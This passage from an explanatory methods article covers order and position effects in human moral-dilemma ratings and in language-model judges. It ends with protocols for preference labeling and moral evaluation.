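It is also hard to measure how one particular case affects another. B follows A only in second position and follows D only in third position, so if B gets a harsher rating after D, the reason could be D or the later position. Researchers can separate the two if they assume that each case influences all the others equally. But the trolley experiments contradict that assumption, since Push changes ratings of Switch more than those of other cases, such as the one where someone pushes three people off the track to save them. To study a particular pair, researchers therefore need additional orders, or a simpler experiment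 with only those two cases and an unrelated one.

A Latin square is impractical for a labeling project with thousands of prompts. Shuffling the prompts separately for each annotator is easier and usually enough, because each prompt then follows different prompts for different annotators. Separate orders would have removed most of the carry-over that Mathur and colleagues found in averaged translation ratings.

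### Balanced averages and isolated judgments

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, the Switch case had an average badness rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. With equal numbers of people in each order, the overall average is about 3.7, but the best estimate of what people think of Switch by itself is 3.2, the average from those who had not yet judged another case.

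Recruiting more participants doesn't remove carry-over from the balanced average. Suppose 400 people judge two cases in balanced order, and ratings of Switch have a standard deviation of 1.5 within each order. The balanced average has a margin of error of about 0.15, but it is 0.5 points too high as an estimate of the isolated judgment. Using only the 200 people who saw Switch first removes the carry-over but increases the margin to about 0.21. With four cases in a Latin square, only a quarter of the answers for each case come from the first position, so using only those answers doubles the margin of error.

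Carry-over also affects comparisons between cases. Push was rated 5.5 when it came first, 2.3 points worse than Switch in the same position. In second position, the difference was only 1.0 (5.2 against 4.2), though the Switch ratings there include people who had seen Drop instead of Push. The balanced averages differ by about 1.7, so a researcher who used them to estimate how differently people judge the two actions before comparing them would underestimate the difference by more than a quarter.

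First-position answers are the right choice for measuring how people judge a case without having considered another one. They are less suitable for measuring what people think after considering related cases, because someone may have learned something from Push. The balanced average is the right choice for predicting the average answer in a survey that uses both orders equally often.

Researchers should make this decision before they see the results. A nonsignificant test for an order effect doesn't justify combining the two orders, because a small study can easily miss an effect large enough to distort the average. The 16-point difference in Lanteri and colleagues' small experiment, for example, was not significant.

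Publishing results for each order lets readers choose the figure they need. An average rating of 3.7 could come from 3.2 in one order and 4.2 in the other, or from 3.7 in both. Averaging paired choices across orders can also produce a ranking that appears in neither order.

### Verdicts from language models

Giving a model each case in a separate conversation prevents one case from influencing the next. Researchers can easily do this for every case, whereas a person can judge only their first case without having seen another. But many users ask several questions in one conversation, so an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves in that setting also has to test conversations with several questions, asked in different orders.

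Answer formats need a different remedy. Huang pairs versions of a question in which opposite answers express the same verdict. Suppose a model chooses the greater-good option 80% of the time when "yes" stands for it and 30% of the time when "no" does. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are these two probabilities, then

stance = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 = 0.1, and pull toward "yes" = *p*₊ − *p*₋ = 0.5.

Both numbers range from −1 to +1, so the model has only a slight preference for the greater-good option and a much stronger bias toward answering "yes". An evaluator who used only the first version would have concluded that the model clearly favored sacrificing someone for the greater good.

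Huang describes balance as "necessary but not sufficient". Even when "yes" and "no" are balanced in this way, detecting a pull toward the affirmative verdict requires letters or other neutral labels. Huang also recommends publishing how much the results vary between equivalent versions of the question, because an average doesn't show this variation.

Letting a model give its decision in free text avoids answer choices, but the second model that classifies the responses needs an option for those that don't commit to either course of action. Forcing these into "yes" or "no" would create verdicts that the first model never gave, so Huang suggests referring such cases to someone else if a real decision depends on them.

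### Judging cases together

Another way to avoid a sequence is to show people all the cases at once. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 study of moral inconsistency, tested whether this makes people's judgments more consistent. In its main experiment, 1,313 participants used a six-point scale to rate five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. Participants gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of pairs.

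Participants then rated the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens as before, and another saw both cases of a pair on the same screen. A third group also saw its original ratings beforehand and had to say whether they were consistent. The inconsistency score was the sum of the differences within the five pairs and could range from 0 to 25.

| | Separate screens | Same screen | Same screen, after a question about consistency |
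|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency in the first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Inconsistency in the second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average reduction per participant | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Answering again made people more consistent, and seeing both cases together helped significantly more. Asking about consistency may have helped slightly more still, but the difference (38% versus 48%) was not significant (p = 0.07). Nearly half of the inconsistent pairs in both same-screen groups remained at least partly inconsistent.

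This is encouraging for anyone who wants considered judgments, but people can also become consistent by changing their better answer to match their worse one. The method also needs equivalent cases. Researchers can't count different ratings of Switch and Push as an error, because philosophers are still trying to determine whether the two differ morally. The study didn't measure whether showing cases together removes case order effects, which could remain because people usually read one case first even when both are on the same screen.

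Seeing cases together can also change which action people consider worse. Landy and colleagues compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People judged the direct killing worse when they rated the actions separately, but the indirect killing worse when they rated the two together. This reversal occurred whether different people used each format or the same people used both.

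One plausible explanation is that the number of lives saved is hard to weigh until two numbers appear side by side. If so, separate ratings give that number too little weight. But a direct comparison could give it too much, by drawing attention away from how the person dies. The reversal alone doesn't show which judgment is better, so joint presentation can't be a neutral correction for separate ratings. A study can collect both kinds of judgment by having people judge cases one at a time and then letting them revise their answers with all the cases in view.

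### Training judges to resist position effects

Developers can also try to train a judge to be less sensitive to position. Rubric-ARM writes a list of criteria and then uses it to compare two responses. Its developers shuffled the order of the responses during training, then tested it and several other judges with the responses in their original order, with every pair reversed, and with a random order for each pair. The table shows accuracy on one instruction-following test, and the average gap between the best and worst of the three arrangements across six tests.

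| Judge | Original order | All pairs reversed | Random order | Average gap, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6% | 75.8% | 51.0% | 22.1 points |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 2.5 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.3 points |

RRM-7B's random-order result looks like guessing. The other two columns show that position changed its verdict in at least 46% of pairs, so the random-order figure alone would have hidden the reason for its poor performance.

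The researchers credit shuffling with much of Rubric-ARM's stability, but they didn't train the same judge without it. An earlier judge, Rubric-RM, also uses written criteria and had an average gap of only 2.5 points without any reinforcement learning. Shuffling during reinforcement learning therefore can't explain most of the difference between RRM-7B and Rubric-ARM. The gaps measure changes in overall accuracy, so small gaps could also hide individual reversals that cancel out.

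Written criteria may be part of the explanation. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested them with models that compare images, without retraining the models. Without criteria, the gap between the results in the two orders was 30.2–34.6. Criteria that the models wrote without human examples reduced it only to 27.8–31.6, while criteria based on human guidance reduced it to 8.9–10.3. If the same is true of text, the quality of the criteria matters more than whether there are any.

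*Writing-Zero* used balanced training data and a further adjustment. Reinforcement learning had brought its judge close to choosing each position equally often, but the split still varied between batches of training examples.

To reduce this variation, the researchers gave more weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the judge was choosing too rarely. In a batch of 100 verdicts with 60 for the first position, correct verdicts for the first position would get a weight of 40/50 = 0.8, and correct verdicts for the second would get 60/50 = 1.2. The next update would push the judge back toward an even split. A graph in the paper shows that the weighting reduced the variation, but the researchers don't give figures for how much. They also don't report how often individual verdicts still reversed, which can happen even when the overall split is even.

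Randomization and counterbalancing reduce the judge model's own position effect, but they can't correct position effects in the human labels used to train it. Detecting those effects would require either a record of the original presentation order or new labels collected with the order reversed.

### A protocol for preference labeling

1. Randomize which response comes first, and check that each source of responses comes first about equally often within every type of prompt. If several annotators label the same pair, divide them evenly between the two orders.
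2. Shuffle the prompts separately for each annotator, and spread out prompts on the same sensitive subject.
3. Save the displayed order, an anonymous annotator code and the item's place in the session with every label. Keep this information when converting the data to chosen and rejected responses.
4. Offer a tie, or at least a way to express a weak preference.
5. Measure the position effect on a sample of pairs for each type of task. With model judges, submit each pair in both orders and repeat one order to measure chance variation. With people, compare how often two annotators disagree when they saw the same order and when they saw opposite orders. If the figures are 25% and 31%, order accounts for about six points of disagreement. For a model judge, 400 pairs are enough to estimate a flip rate of 20% to within about four points.
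6. Publish the flip rate, the net position bias and the rate of change between identical requests. If the position effect is large, include it in the statistical model or collect both orders for the whole dataset.
7. Calculate uncertainty from the number of prompts, not just the number of labels. In *OSCAR*'s simulations, 95% confidence intervals that treated several judgments of the same prompt as independent contained the true value only about 83% of the time.

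### A protocol for moral evaluation

1. Decide in advance whether the aim is to measure judgments of isolated cases, judgments after considering other cases, or direct comparisons.
2. For isolated judgments, give each person one case or plan to analyze only first-position answers. Give language models each case in a separate conversation.
3. To measure case order effects, include groups that judge each case alone, after the other case and after an unrelated one.
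4. If the prompt includes arguments for and against an action, use both orders. Do the same for descriptions of the available actions.
5. With language models, vary the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the meaning of the labels independently. Compare the results with decisions in free text, and allow for responses without a clear verdict.
6. Repeat identical prompts on the same day as the reordered ones, and record the model version, date and reasoning setting.
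7. Publish the results for each order before giving any average. Include the number of cases as well as the number of answers, because many answers about a few dilemmas reveal little about other dilemmas.
8. If people may revise their answers after seeing all the cases, report the original and revised answers separately.
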